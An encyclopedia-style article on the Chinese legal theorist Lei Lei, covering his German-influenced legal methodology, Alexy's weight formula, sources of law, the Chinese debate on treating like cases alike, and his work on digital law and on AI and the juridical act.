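# Lei Lei: Legal Theorist at China University of Political Science and Law

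## Lei Lei's training, posts and place in Chinese legal theory

Lei Lei (雷磊) is a Chinese legal theorist who holds the Qian Duansheng chair at China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) in Beijing. Lei's main field is legal methodology, the study of how lawyers and judges should interpret law, fill its gaps and justify decisions. Much of that field comes from Germany, and Lei's early work on legal norms and reasoning starts from German theories. Lei's more recent articles deal with digital law and with AI in the courts.

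### Career

Chinese law journals print an author's rank under each article, which makes Lei's rise at CUPL easy to follow. In 2009, Lei was a doctoral student in legal theory there and published one article in mainland China and another in Taiwan. The mainland article, *法律推理基本形式的结构分析*, analyzes the basic forms of legal reasoning. The Taiwanese article, *法律規範的同位階衝突及解決*, is about conflicts between legal norms of equal rank. Lei drew on the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy in both.

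By April 2012, Lei had a doctorate in law and was a lecturer at CUPL's Law School, as listed in Lei's article on the coherence of legal systems, *融贯性与法律体系的建构* (2012). Lei was an associate professor by August 2015, when *法律方法、法的安定性与法治* (2015) came out, and a full professor by the time *法教义学与法治* (2018) appeared. These are the articles' dates, so the promotions may have come somewhat earlier.

Lei was dean of the Law School and held the Qian Duansheng chair on 12 October 2024, according to Beijing Normal University Law School's *The 38th Lecture of the BNU Legal Lecture Series* (2024), an account of a guest lecture. The author note in Lei's November 2025 article, *Is There Still Room for the Application of Legal Methodology* (2025), lists the chair but not the deanship. Lei may still be dean, since the English version of the note omits even the chair. The article is part of a 2024 major project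 of China's National Social Science Fund on how the legal system should respond to the current technological revolution.

Bu Yuanshi, a law professor at the University of Freiburg in Germany, thanks Lei in footnotes to two papers. In *法教义学的显性化与作为方法的法教义学*, an article on German legal doctrine, Bu thanks Lei for detailed answers and corrections on several questions. In *中国法科学生留学德国四十年的回顾与展望*, a survey of Chinese doctoral students of law in Germany, the thanks are for help in translating the legal terms in their thesis titles. These acknowledgements are minor, but they are some sign of Lei's standing, because Bu teaches law in Germany and the questions were about German law.

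### Legal methodology and legal doctrine

China, like Germany, has a legal system built on statutes. A judge has to apply a general rule, written in advance by a legislature, to a particular dispute. In the simplest case, which lawyers call subsumption, the judge only has to establish that the facts meet the rule's conditions, and the rule's consequence follows.

It is rarely so simple, as a German case that Lei discussed in 2009 shows. A rule makes robbery with a weapon aggravated robbery, and someone commits a robbery with hydrochloric acid. The judge cannot yet deduce a result, because the rule is about weapons and the facts are about acid. Restating the rule as "robbery with acid is aggravated robbery" would make the deduction valid, but Lei rejects this because it replaces the text of the statute with a new rule that the judge has made up for the case. Instead, the judge has to state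 openly that acid counts as a weapon and give reasons for treating it as one. Legal methodology supplies the standards for judging those reasons.

Zheng Yongliu had argued in *法律判断形成的模式* (2004) that most application of law is of this more difficult kind. The facts and norms do not match at first, so the judge describes the facts in more general terms, makes the norm more specific, and looks back and forth between the two until they match. Only then can the judge deduce a result.

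Any statute may have gaps, as Qu Maohui pointed out in *类推适用的私法价值与司法运用* (2005), and a judge may not refuse to decide a case because the statute does not cover it. Judges usually fill such gaps by analogy, applying a rule that the legislature made for a similar situation. Qu wanted China's future civil code to recognise analogy and set definite rules for it. In criminal law, analogy causes alarm. A Nanjing prosecution over same-sex prostitution was among the cases that prompted Lei's 2009 article, and Lei cites a 2004 newspaper commentary warning that the case must not "revive" conviction by analogy.

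The more a judge may do beyond plain deduction, the harder it is to predict the result, and predictability, which lawyers call legal certainty, is a large part of what people want from the rule of law. Lei answered this objection in 2015 by arguing that legal methods also limit the judge. While interpreting, a judge has to stay within the possible meaning of the words, respect precedent and settled doctrine, follow an order among the methods of interpretation, and keep to the constitution. A judge who goes beyond the wording must count the loss of certainty as a reason against doing so and carries a burden of argument. Lei concludes that legal methods can secure as much certainty as law allows, but not that judges in fact use them that way.

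Legal doctrine (法教义学, after the German *Rechtsdogmatik*) is closely related to legal methodology. It is the systematic study of valid law from within, and it takes the law's norms as binding. Rolf Stürner, an emeritus professor at Freiburg, explains in *法教义学对中国法律思维的意义* (2025) that doctrine starts from the law in force and sorts individual cases under basic rules and principles. German jurists have built up a detailed layer of doctrine between the single case and the general rule. A judge with an everyday case can rely on it and need not think through every question of justice afresh, which saves time and promotes legal certainty.

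In 2018, Lei distinguished doctrine as a body of knowledge, which is roughly what Stürner describes, from doctrine as a method. Lei argued that the method promotes legal certainty and helps jurists build a coherent legal system. Lei treats certainty and coherence as the minimum content of the rule of law, so on this view doctrine matters whichever fuller idea of the rule of law one prefers. The boundary between the method of doctrine and legal methodology is less clear. Bu found that German scholars still disagree about it, and noticed that the definitions are circular, because the concept of doctrine and the method of doctrine each depend on the other.

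In *法教義學的基本立場*, an article on the basic standpoints of legal doctrine, Lei argues that norms are the basis and framework of a judicial decision, but that facts about the world and value judgments have to enter within that framework. For Lei, treating norms as binding does not mean refusing to consider anything else, but doctrine does rule out decisions that treat the norms as optional.

### Two waves of Chinese interest

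In October 2024, Lei lectured to nearly a hundred students at Beijing Normal University on the history of this subject in mainland China and criticized its present state. According to Beijing Normal University Law School, Lei described two waves of interest over three decades. Legal theorists led the first, in the 2000s, which Lei called the "foundation period", and wrote on broad themes. Specialists in particular branches of law have led the second, over the past decade, which Lei called the "era of normalization". They tie questions of method to particular statutes and to what courts do.

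A forum from 2013 shows the change under way. The editors of the journal *法学研究* introduced it by remarking that China's legal development had turned from making laws to implementing them. Feng Jun, a criminal lawyer at Renmin University, wrote in the opening contribution to *法学研究方法的理论与实践* (2013) that the statutes on crime and punishment had become so comprehensive that many scholars now tried to understand the provisions and read them in the best light, rather than criticise them. Feng also mentions an article on the methodology of criminal law doctrine that Chen Xingliang published in 2005, in the middle of Lei's first wave. The waves are therefore not sharply divided, though Lei spoke only of who led them.

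Bu Yuanshi observed in *法教义学与法学方法论话题在德国21世纪的兴起与最新研究动向* that German and Chinese jurists returned to doctrine and methodology at almost the same time, and even in the same ways, with special journal issues and annual meetings on the topic. Bu thought the discussion in China was more about finding an approach to research that suited the country.

Lei sorted the debates of both waves into eight themes:

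- whether the discipline is about "legal method" or "legal methods" (presumably the Chinese terms 法学方法 and 法律方法, the methods of legal scholarship and those of legal practice)
- legal interpretation and the theory of norms
- legal argumentation, that is, giving reasons that justify a decision, as distinct from the psychological process that led to it
- the history of method, from a jurisprudence that derived decisions from legal concepts to one that looks to the values behind the rules
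- whether legal scholarship should be doctrinal or a social science
- whether lawyers should think from rules or from consequences
- whether a source of law is a form in which law appears or a basis for judgment
- whether deciding like cases alike is a moral demand or a legal duty

The related questions about social science and consequences have caused the most heated disputes. The legal scholar Su Li denied that lawyers have a distinct doctrinal way of thinking and praised American realist judges, who look past the statute to the results. Sun Xiaoxia, a law professor at Fudan University, replied in *法律人思维的二元论* (2013) that lawyers must both follow rules and, where a rule fits life badly, consider the consequences. Sun argued that Su Li had overlooked the ways doctrine already contains of going beyond the text. Song Xuguang, then a doctoral student at CUPL, proposed a division of labour in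 *面对社科法学挑战的法教义学*. Social scientists would supply findings about the world, and doctrine would remain central, absorbing those findings and putting them into legal form.

Lei's position is closer to Song's than to Su Li's. In *反思司法裁判中的后果考量* (2019), Lei distinguishes consequentialism, the view that results decide the case, from arguments that cite consequences as just one reason. Lei argues that, as a general account of judging, consequentialism neither correctly describes how judges find a decision nor provides a way to justify it. Arguments from consequences are acceptable to Lei, but existing methods already have room for them, chiefly where a judge interprets a statute by its objective purpose, so Lei does not consider them a new method, let alone one that governs the others.

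### "Chinese juristic methodology"

Besides the move towards branches of law, Beijing Normal University Law School recorded two other trends that Lei saw in Chinese research. Scholars who used to introduce foreign theories now help build theory from Chinese practice, and an analytical approach that aims at more precise legal reasoning has begun to attract attention. Lei's 2009 article, which uses logical notation for each form of inference, was an early example of this approach.

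Lei was less content with the state of the field. Lei ended the lecture with four points for reflection, on the depth of the research, the wider setting in which it develops, the relation between *dao* and *shu* (the way and the techniques), and the usefulness of the results to the courts. Lei's main demand then was that scholars move from "juristic methodology in China" to a "Chinese juristic methodology" that suits the realities of Chinese courts and offers solutions that embody Chinese values and are also valid as theory elsewhere.

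It is not obvious how one method can do both. Lei had an easier version of the programme in 2018. Doctrinal knowledge was to be local, built up by Chinese jurists from court decisions, customs and commentaries on statutes, while the study of method could remain general. In the lecture, Lei extended the demand to the method itself. The German lawyer Patrick Oei tries something similar in *Rechtsmethodik in China*, outlining a specifically Chinese methodology from Chinese debates on interpretation, hard cases and "guiding cases", a reform that gives selected court decisions a special role. Wang Liming, a civil lawyer at Renmin University, goes further than Lei in *从法教义学迈向法释义学* (2025). He argues that German doctrine grew out of German history and culture, that China can hardly adopt it whole, and that Chinese jurists should construct an autonomous system under another name.

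The name was also questioned at the lecture by Wang Xiong, an associate professor at CUPL, who noted that the Chinese word for doctrine has its roots in Christian theology, where doctrines are not open to criticism, and asked whether the translation makes law look equally beyond criticism. Lei had conceded part of this in a 2018 footnote, writing that the word has negative associations in Chinese and that the translation remains open to discussion. Lei kept it because scholars already understood it and nobody had a better one. Wang Liming finds that reason insufficient and argues that the name misleads people about what it describes. Wang Xiong also asked whether Chinese methodology might have a domestic predecessor in the practice of annotating laws, which goes back to the Han dynasty.

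Guo Ye, also of CUPL, thought that for the present the subject amounts to the "Sinicization" of an imported methodology. Guo defended the import, saying that it makes up for weaknesses in traditional Chinese habits of thought and helps to form a legal profession. Guo also asked whether scholars should combine it with the study of classic cases and ancient Chinese judicial thought, and how it should deal with new technologies. Yang Xu of Beijing Normal University argued for working from particular fields of law. Yang gave the example that jurists often speak of uncertain legal concepts and of concepts that call for a value judgment, and that finding out whether these are the same takes work in a specific field.

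Liang Yingxiu, the host and the dean of Beijing Normal University's Law School, returned to technology at the close, saying that research on method would have to adjust to AI. Lei's November 2025 article addresses this question directly, starting in its title.

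## Legal norms and legal reasoning: the books and their German sources

Lei's books cover many of the same topics as the early articles, as their titles suggest. They include *类比法律论证* (on argument by analogy), *规范理论与法律论证* (on the theory of norms and legal argumentation), *规范、逻辑与法律论证* (on norms, logic and argumentation) and *法律体系、法律方法与法治* (on the legal system, legal method and the rule of law). The third has the same title as a research project that China's Ministry of Education funded from 2011. That project also produced two of the articles discussed below.

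Lei also translates from German. Law Press in Beijing published Lei's Chinese versions of Hans Kelsen's *Pure Theory of Law* in 2021 and of Karl Larenz's *Richtiges Recht*, a book on the ethical foundations of law, in 2022. Lei draws on both in *法秩序统一性原理之建构* (2025), an article on the unity of the legal order. Kelsen, an Austrian, described law as a hierarchy in which each norm is valid because a higher norm authorises someone to make it. Larenz looked for the ideas of justice that different branches of law share.

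Robert Alexy is the German author who matters most for Lei's theory of reasoning. According to Niu Zihan and Xiong Minghui in *中国法律论证学的语用转向* (2024), Chinese scholars studied the use of logic in law in the 1980s, turned to legal reasoning in the 1990s, and took up legal argumentation from Europe and America early this century. Lei's first articles appeared at the end of that last shift and cite Alexy in both German and Shu Guoying's Chinese translation.

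### The form of a legal rule

Most Chinese textbooks and bar examination preparation books used to teach that a legal rule has three elements: the conditions under which it applies, a pattern of conduct (what one may, must or must not do), and a legal consequence. In *法律规则的逻辑结构* (2013), Lei argued that it has only two, the conditions and the consequence. His main reason was that a theory of the structure of rules should fit the way lawyers reason with them. A rule with two parts is a conditional, "if T, then R ought to follow", which a judge can use directly as a premise.

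This assumes that one can reason logically with norms, which Kelsen denied late in life. He held that the individual norm "this car must stay out" does not follow from the general norm "cars must stay out". He argued that a norm depends on an act of will, so somebody has to will the individual norm as well. He also argued that logic deals with what is true or false, and norms are neither.

Lei replied in *邏輯推斷抑或意志行為?* (2012), first given as a talk in Beijing in 2011, where Alexy commented on it. Lei says the argument from will confuses two concepts of a norm and so fails to refute its target. On Lei's account, a norm understood as an "ought" sentence has a kind of validity that works like truth, which a general sentence can pass on to an individual one. The general norm justifies the individual one, whatever went on in the judge's mind. In the 2025 article on the legal order, Lei still held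 this view, granting that applying a norm leaves room for acts of will but calling individual norms the logical consequences of general ones.

### Internal and external justification

Alexy divides the justification of a decision into two parts. Internal justification shows that the decision follows logically from its premises. External justification gives reasons for the premises themselves. In its simplest form, the internal part is a syllogism:

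1. For all x, if Tx, then ORx.
2. Ta.
3. Therefore ORa.

T stands for the rule's conditions, OR for what ought to follow, and a for the case at hand. Lei explains in the 2009 article on the forms of legal reasoning that this form is enough only where the terms are clear, as numbers are. Otherwise Alexy inserts further premises, which he calls rules for the use of words, until nobody disputes how the last expression applies to the facts.

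An invented case, which is not one of Lei's, shows how this works. A park rule reads "Vehicles may not enter the park", and someone arrives on an electric scooter. The justification needs four lines:

1. If anything is a vehicle, it may not enter the park.
2. If anything is an electric scooter, it is a vehicle.
3. This is an electric scooter.
4. Therefore it may not enter the park.

The deduction is valid, so any dispute has to be about the second line, the interpretive premise. The park keeper might support it by saying that anything motorised that carries a person is a vehicle. The rider can answer that motorised wheelchairs would then be banned too. The keeper might appeal to the rule's purpose, presumably to keep walkers safe, and the rider might cite a traffic statute that treats scooters like bicycles. These arguments are all external justification. The schema cannot settle the dispute,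 but it shows which premise the court has to defend.

Alexy worked out the extra premises only for the conditions of a rule, although he knew that the consequence can be unclear too. Lei added them for the consequence, so Lei's schema has interpretive premises on both sides of the conditional. Lei's example, also a park rule, comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. It is unclear whether "enter the park" means only driving through or also parking there, and whether it matters if one parks on a footpath or on disused ground. The same kind of question arises if the scooter rider gets off and pushes.

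### Rules, principles and weighing

Alexy distinguishes two kinds of norm, rules and principles. A rule either applies or does not, whereas a principle, such as the protection of health or of property, must be realised as far as the facts and the rest of the law allow. Because the rest of the law includes competing principles, a court has to weigh one principle against another. The result holds only for the circumstances of the case, and the losing principle remains valid.

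Alexy's guide to weighing is that the more a decision harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. The weight formula puts this into numbers:

W(i,j) = (I(i) × W(i) × S(i)) / (I(j) × W(j) × S(j))

Here i and j are the two principles. I is the seriousness of the harm to each, W its abstract weight apart from the case, and S the certainty of the factual assumptions. Light, medium and serious harm count as 1, 2 and 4, and certainty counts as 1, 1/2 or 1/4. If the result is above 1, principle i prevails. If the abstract weights are equal, a serious harm that rests on very uncertain facts scores 4 × 1/4 = 1 and is outweighed by a medium harm that is certain, which scores 2.

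Lei defended the formula even for principles that seem to rule out weighing. Human dignity, which many constitutions treat as absolute, would have infinite abstract weight. This works when dignity is on only one side, but when it is on both, the formula divides infinity by infinity and gives no result.

Courts use the proportionality test to ask whether a measure is suitable, necessary and not excessive for its purpose. In *比例原则的规范论基础与方法论定位* (2025), Lei extends the range of weighing by arguing that this test can be used wherever lawyers apply principles, not only where the state limits fundamental rights. The claim is more modest than it sounds, because Lei regards proportionality as a framework for arguing about means and ends, not a standard with content of its own. In Lei's account, it also needs the weight formula to be precise and a theory of rational argument to be objective.

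### Lei's changes to Alexy

Lei began the 2009 article by choosing between two German models of legal reasoning. Arthur Kaufmann had listed four forms: deduction, induction, abduction (guessing at a premise that would lead to an assumed result) and analogy. Analogy was the most important in his theory, and Alexy joked that it was the king and deduction the maid. Alexy's own list was subsumption, weighing and analogy. Lei sided with Alexy, arguing that induction and abduction belong to finding a decision, not to justifying it. Someone who observes that many aggravated robberies had economic motives cannot infer that a robbery with an economic motive is aggravated, because the motive explains the robberies but is not a legal reason for the heavier category.

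Lei then made three criticisms of Alexy. The first is that rules can also require weighing, and principles can also involve subsumption. If an ambulance with a dying patient has to cross the park, the rule against motor vehicles conflicts with the principle that the law protects life and health, so subsumption alone cannot decide the case. Lei's solution is to consider the principles behind the rule. These are environmental protection and freedom of movement, and whoever made the rule put the environment first. The rule is also supported by a formal principle, that people must follow rules made by a legitimate authority. The ambulance may pass if life and health, together with freedom of movement, outweigh the environment together with the formal principle. Lei adds that the principles on one side must not overlap, or the court would count the same thing twice.

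Lei's second criticism is that Alexy gave analogy no structure comparable to that of the other two forms. In Alexy's scheme, one party cites an earlier case that shares certain features with the new one, and the other party points out a difference or cites another case. Lei objected that the scheme provides no way to decide between the two parties.

Lei's third criticism, which he considered the most important, is that Alexy left the forms of reasoning outside the process of argument. Lei puts them into three stages. First, each party constructs an argument in the form of a subsumption, even if it starts from a principle. Then the arguments meet and the court weighs them. Finally, the court states the outcome as a rule for cases of this kind and deduces the decision from it. Such a rule may look like the one Lei rejected in the acid case, "robbery with acid is aggravated robbery", but it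 is acceptable because the court states it at the end, after giving its reasons, rather than at the beginning in place of the statute.

Analogy has a place in this process when no rule covers the case. Suppose that the park rule says only "Cars may not enter". An electric scooter is not a car on any reading, so the court has a gap to fill. (It decides only whether the scooter may come in. Punishing the rider by analogy would be another matter.)

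The court first looks for rules that answer the same practical question, which Lei calls relevant similarity. A shared purpose is not enough. Lei remarks that a ban on spitting may protect the environment, as a ban on cars does, but nobody would apply the spitting ban to a motorcycle in an amusement park. For the scooter, the court might find the rule on cars and another that allows bicycles on the paths.

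The court then has to decide which similarity is decisive, and Lei again relies on weighing. For him, whether a scooter is more like a car or a bicycle depends on the principles behind the two rules, such as pedestrian safety and freedom of movement. Suppose that admitting scooters would do medium harm to safety, but the facts supporting this are only half certain, while excluding them would certainly do light harm to freedom of movement. With equal abstract weights, both sides score 1 and weighing gives the court no answer. If accident records then make the danger certain, safety scores 2 and the court excludes scooters. Lei leaves the formal principle out of this calculation because the rule on cars has no authority over cases it does not cover.

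Somebody first has to judge what all these numbers should be. At the end of the 2009 article, Lei admitted that the forms cannot fix the values in the formula or define relevant similarity, and that they do not guarantee one right answer. In the article on conflicting norms from the same year, Lei called the objectivity of value judgments the core of the difficulty and hoped that a procedure of rational argument would help. The theory seems to be a useful way of making a judge's evaluations visible and open to criticism, though it falls well short of a decision procedure.

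### Sources of law

Every subsumption starts from a general norm, and Lei's theory of sources is about which norms a judge may use. In an article on custom, *习惯作为法源?*, Lei defines a source of law as an authority from which a judge takes the basis of a decision. Lei distinguishes sources of validity, which are binding in themselves, from sources of cognition, which supply content but need recognition from a source of validity. Lei holds that only statutes are sources of validity in China today. Article 10 of the Civil Code lets judges apply custom where the law has no provision. A judge who does this is still deciding by law, and the binding force comes from Article 10, not from the custom.

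In *法律渊源:这个概念如何有意义?* (2024), Chen Jinghui of Renmin University objects to this kind of definition. Chen argues that if sources are whatever judges base decisions on, one has to accept the false claim that judgments are law. Lei's article on the legal order contains a possible answer, though it is not presented as a reply to Chen. Lei classes judgments as individual norms, which belong to the "legal order", while "law" and the "legal system" consist only of general norms. Whether this meets the objection depends on how much weight one gives this distinction.

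### Must judges decide like cases alike?

The theory of sources also underlies Lei's position in a long Chinese dispute about whether judges have a legal duty to decide like cases alike. The question is separate from analogy, since a judge can have a duty to treat two cases alike even where a statute plainly covers both and leaves no gap to fill. Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases be Treated Alike?*, warns that people often confuse the slogan with the rationale of analogical reasoning and with the value of coherence.

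The dispute became practical when the Supreme People's Court issued its first guiding cases in December 2011. Zhang Qi, a law professor at Peking University, cites a survey of ten pilot courts in Sichuan from around that time, in which 93.7% of the judges said they habitually looked for similar cases. In *论类似案件应当类似审判* (2014), Zhang argues that treating like cases alike is a legal principle because it is a basic requirement of formal justice, restrains judges' discretion, has a basis in Chinese law, and agrees with the duty to decide by law. Zhang adds that this status would give it enough authority and an institutional guarantee. That last point is a reason to make like treatment a legal duty, but does not show that it already is one.

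Lei's CUPL colleague Sun Haibo, in *Like Cases Be Treated Alike* (2019), also calls like treatment a legal principle that binds judges. Sun was answering sceptics who call it a "myth" of the rule of law. One sceptic, Zhou Shaohua, argues in *刑事案件"同案同判"的理性审视* (2020) that no two cases are absolutely identical, and that a formal demand for identical judgments gives courts little guidance. Zhou would keep a looser requirement that similar cases receive similar judgments, and accept different sentences as long as the punishments remain in proportion.

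Lei agrees that the cases need not be identical. The 2025 article defines cases as "like" if they are similar in relevant respects, and judging that similarity is already a legal evaluation. Likeness gives the judge only a prima facie reason to decide the same way, which justice in the individual case can outweigh. Lei values like treatment because it carries the value judgment of an earlier decision into later ones and lets the public see that the law is predictable.

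But Lei argues that outside the common law countries, which follow precedent, treating like cases alike is a moral duty of the judicial office and has no legally binding force. China's guiding cases and its system of searching for similar cases are meant to unify the application of law, but neither guiding cases nor other published model cases have legal effect. Yang Zhiwen reached nearly the same conclusion in *"同案同判"的性质及其证立理据* (2021), describing a special moral duty that belongs to the professional ethics of judges.

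Lei's argument is weakest on guiding cases. Officially, courts "should refer to" these when they try similar cases, and *"应当参照":适度变通的类案同判义务* (2024) reads this as a real duty, conditional on similarity, that lets judges adapt the result. Lei's own theory of sources allows for this reading, because it lists guiding cases among the things that can become sources of cognition if a statute recognises them. Lei could reply that any binding force would then come from the statute, as it does with custom. But a judge who ignored a relevant guiding case might still be breaking the law, and it would matter little to the parties whether the judge had broken the statute or the case. Lei's position is much stronger for ordinary earlier judgments, which no such wording covers.

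A further question is whether treating like cases alike adds anything to deciding by law. The title of another article by Lei, from 2021, calls it a "derivative duty". If every judge applied the law correctly, like cases would mostly come out alike anyway. *同案同判的法律一般性根基* (2024) objects that courts sometimes follow wrong precedents, which makes sense only if consistency has a value of its own. This objection counts against a purely derivative duty, but less against Lei's 2025 account, which treats predictability as a reason in its own right. Lei does not discuss wrong precedents there.

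Others have tried to reconcile the two sides. *类案类判:道德应当还是法律应当* (2024) treats the demand as both legal and moral, and normally gives the legal aspect priority. Ai Jiahui, of East China University of Political Science and Law, argues in *内嵌"同案同判"的"依法裁判"* (2025) that if law is understood as a system of purposes, principles and rules, deciding by law already includes treating like cases alike, in different forms for easy and hard cases.

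The camps differ less in practice than their labels suggest, because both Lei and several scholars who speak of a legal duty allow exceptions. *差异化判决的说理义务及其逻辑展开* (2026), by Liu Lei of Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, takes up the remaining question of what a judge owes the parties when departing from an earlier decision. Liu wants judges to explain whether they see the facts, weigh the values or interpret the law differently, and regards this duty as distinct from the general duty to give reasons for judgments.

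## New technology, the basic categories of law and the dispute over digital law

Lei's writing on technology dates back at least to *中国特色社会主义智慧法治建设论纲* (early 2020), an outline of a "smart rule of law" for China. Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang cite it in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）* (2024), a survey of Chinese research on digital law, the proposed discipline that studies legal questions raised by data, algorithms and AI. In the same year, Lei published two articles on the general theory of law, which studies the basic categories of law, the concepts that all its branches share, such as right, duty and liability.

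Lei combined the two interests in *新科技时代的法学基本范畴* (2023), which discusses how new technology challenges the basic categories of law. *ChatGPT对法律人主体性的挑战*, from about the same time, covers ChatGPT's challenge to lawyers as subjects. Lei returned to the basic categories in *新时代法学基本范畴的重构* (2024), which sets out a plan for rebuilding them.

Technology appeared in the titles of Lei's articles a little earlier than in the titles of the grants that supported them. Two Ministry of Education projects supported the 2024 article, one on Xi Jinping's thought on the rule of law and the Chinese system of legal scholarship, the other on jurisprudence "in the mirror of the times". Neither project's title mentions technology. The title of the 2024 national major project that supported Lei's November 2025 article does. That project has also supported *数字司法的方法论立场* (2026), another article on AI in the courts.

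### Why rebuild the categories?

The present categories are largely German. In Lei's account, German scholars turned Roman law into a set of general concepts for private law and then adapted these to public law. They divided law into "objective law" (the norms) and "subjective law" (the rights people hold under them). The German word *Recht* covers both. Lei thinks this scheme suited an industrial society with liberal politics because it put the individual's rights before the norms. China adopted it in the late Qing dynasty, mostly through Japan. The Soviet theory that China copied after 1949 changed the content but kept the framework.

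Lei has two reasons for changing the framework now. The political reason is that the Communist Party declared a "new era" at its 2017 congress, and Lei wants the categories to include the political aims of that era. The technological reason is that data and algorithms have become factors of production and now record a person's private life from birth to death. Lei borrows a contrast from Ma Changshan, a leading advocate of digital law. Modern law was made for physical space, trade in goods, and actors who were human beings or companies, while the law of the new age also has to deal with digital space, trade in information, and people who have a digital identity besides their biological one.

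Lei presents these reasons side by side, but they support different conclusions. If technology creates situations that a concept cannot describe, that is evidence against the concept. A new political programme may be a reason to want other concepts, but it does not show that the old ones fail.

Lei concedes that technology challenges the basic categories of law less obviously than it challenges legal method or values. But this challenge may matter more, because if it succeeded, the underlying logic of all legal science would have to change. Lei leaves open whether it will succeed.

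Lei compares the basic categories of law to a common vocabulary, to computer chips and to a grammar. As a vocabulary, they give all branches of law the same terms. German jurists developed a general theory for this purpose in the later nineteenth century, because the doctrine of one branch can only order that branch's own concepts. The phrase "thought chips", which Lei shares with the legal theorist Zhang Wenxian, compares Chinese jurists' dependence on imported concepts to Chinese industry's dependence on imported chips. Lei says that without these concepts Chinese jurists would have no voice at all. As a grammar, the categories let them speak to foreign jurists. Lei thinks Western terms still dominate these exchanges, above all in international law, and that China needs either new concepts or new meanings for the old ones.

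### Three traditions

Lei wants the new categories to combine traditional Chinese legal thought, Western legal thought and Marxism, taking from Marxism its method and not the particular opinions that Marxists held about their own times. The example is the "legal relationship", which Soviet jurists defined as a social relation shaped by legal norms. In the 1980s, Chinese scholars made it a stage in a process in which the legislature lays down abstract rights and duties, an event turns them into rights and duties between particular people, and these people then exercise or perform them. Chinese scholars also added the human body and person to the possible objects of a legal relationship. Lei suggests that this was perhaps because doctors had begun to transplant organs.

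Lei accepts some parts of the Chinese tradition and rejects others. *Minzhu*, today's word for democracy, once meant ruling on the people's behalf, and Lei wants to discard that meaning. The old idea of *lü*, a statute that applies evenly, like a measuring line, can become part of the rule of law if scholars add limits on power and the protection of rights.

Lei accepts freedom, equality, democracy and human rights from the West as basic values, but urges caution about ideas in tension with China's political position and institutions. Lei gives no example of such an idea, so it is hard to tell how much Lei would exclude.

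The categories should also draw on a century of legal practice under the Communist Party. Lei does not think that experience turns into theory by itself, and so relies on "constructive interpretation", a method of the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The scholar looks for a value that fits the practice, then asks how the practice would have to change to serve that value best. Using a partly American method to make Chinese categories is consistent with Lei's view that "Chinese" describes where a concept comes from (Chinese scholars, history and practice), while "universal" describes where it is valid. Lei warns that insisting on China's special character shows a lack of confidence, since it implies that Western theory is universal and Chinese theory the exception.

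This helps with the difficulty in Lei's call, in the October 2024 lecture, for a Chinese methodology that is also valid elsewhere. A concept can be Chinese in origin and general in use without contradiction. Each concept still has to be shown to be both, and Lei's three examples of original Chinese concepts fall some way short of that. All three are official terms: the "rule-of-law system", "whole-process people's democracy" and the "track of the rule of law". Lei praises them but asks what justifies putting the Party's internal rules in one system with state law, what kind of democracy is the opposite of the whole-process kind, and whether whole-process democracy can prevent a tyranny of the majority. Lei leaves these questions to later research.

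### A system built on "law" and "rule of law"

Lei wants the finished categories to form a system with two concepts at the top, "law" and "rule of law". The part under "law" is static and can follow the German model, which divides law into objective and subjective law and then subdivides each further. Rights, for example, are either absolute or relative. Absolute rights include rights of control, which cover property and intellectual property. Property is either full ownership or a limited right such as a mortgage. At each step, the subdivisions should cover everything without overlapping, as "adults" and "minors" cover all people.

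The part under "rule of law" is dynamic, because ruling is an activity. It would cover making, enforcing, applying and obeying the law, as well as modernising the legal system. Lei considers this the difference from Western theory, which usually treats the categories as static, and cites Kelsen as the typical case. The contrast is somewhat too sharp, since Kelsen's *Pure Theory of Law* has a chapter on the dynamics of law as well as one on its statics. Lei's second part would still contain a good deal that Kelsen's theory leaves out, however, because it is about governing a country, whereas Kelsen's dynamics are about the hierarchy of norms.

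The proposal has little content so far. Lei lists as open questions what criterion to use in dividing "rule of law", how to keep the divisions from overlapping, and how the two parts fit together. Lei calls the proposal "one possible approach" to overtaking Western legal science and ends the article by asking for patience, since a new set of categories amounts to a new tradition of knowledge, which takes a long time to form. Lei adds that scholars should not turn political anxiety into academic anxiety.

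### What AI does to the juridical act

Lei examines only one category in detail in light of AI, the juridical act (法律行为, German *Rechtsgeschäft*). In a juridical act, such as making a contract or a will, people bring about a legal effect by declaring that they want it. The act consists of an inner will and an outward declaration of that will. The concept expresses private autonomy, the idea that people may create their own obligations, and has therefore helped to distinguish private law from public law.

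Lei's example is an AI system that books a haircut or a restaurant table. The argument goes as follows:

1. A will is an idea, and only a mind can have ideas.
2. A mind needs a material basis, and AI does not have a human mind in this material sense.
3. So there is no will behind what the system declares.
4. The system can still make standard declarations, following rules that a programmer gave it or that it learned, and everyday dealings go on as before.
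5. So there can be a declaration without a will.

If this is right, a juridical act could be a purely formulaic announcement that takes effect according to its outward content. Lei limits the claim to routine dealings of this kind, but adds that they may also occur in public law, in which case the concept of a juridical act would no longer distinguish private law from public law.

An obvious objection is that the customer has a will even if the system has none. Someone who tells a program to book a haircut for Thursday wants the haircut, and the program only passes on that wish. China's E-Commerce Law of 2018 similarly makes a contract concluded through an automated system binding on the party that uses the system. Lei could reply that this statute determines who is bound without reference to a will behind the particular contract, which is close to what one would expect if the argument were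 right. This reply is stronger the more the system decides. The customer's will covers nearly everything that matters about the haircut, but if a system chose the goods, the seller and the price from patterns it had learned, the customer would have wanted the contract only in a very general sense.

The law also already makes exceptions that hold people to what they declared, whatever they privately intended. AI would make such exceptions common, but that would not mean the concept had broken down. Sun Jianwei, an editor of the law journal *东方法学*, takes this more conservative view in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* (2026), a survey of how law journals have responded to digital law. Sun thinks digital technology has left private autonomy and the other basic principles intact, and that lawyers can solve many of the new problems by reading existing concepts more broadly.

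### Is digital law a discipline?

Research on digital law has grown quickly. Sun Jianwei searched the journals of the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index for thirteen terms and found 787 law articles on digital subjects in 2016, or 8.9% of all law articles. In 2024 there were 1,935, or 23.4%. The terms include "network" and "personal information", so the count must include many articles whose authors would call themselves criminal or civil lawyers. Growth has levelled off, with slightly fewer such articles in 2024 than in 2023.

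In February 2023, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council listed digital law among the new disciplines that universities should develop faster. This settled its official status, but scholars still disagree about what it is. Ma Changshan has the most ambitious view. In Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang's summary, he sees digital law as the upgrade of modern legal science for the digital age, rather than an addition to it or a branch of it.

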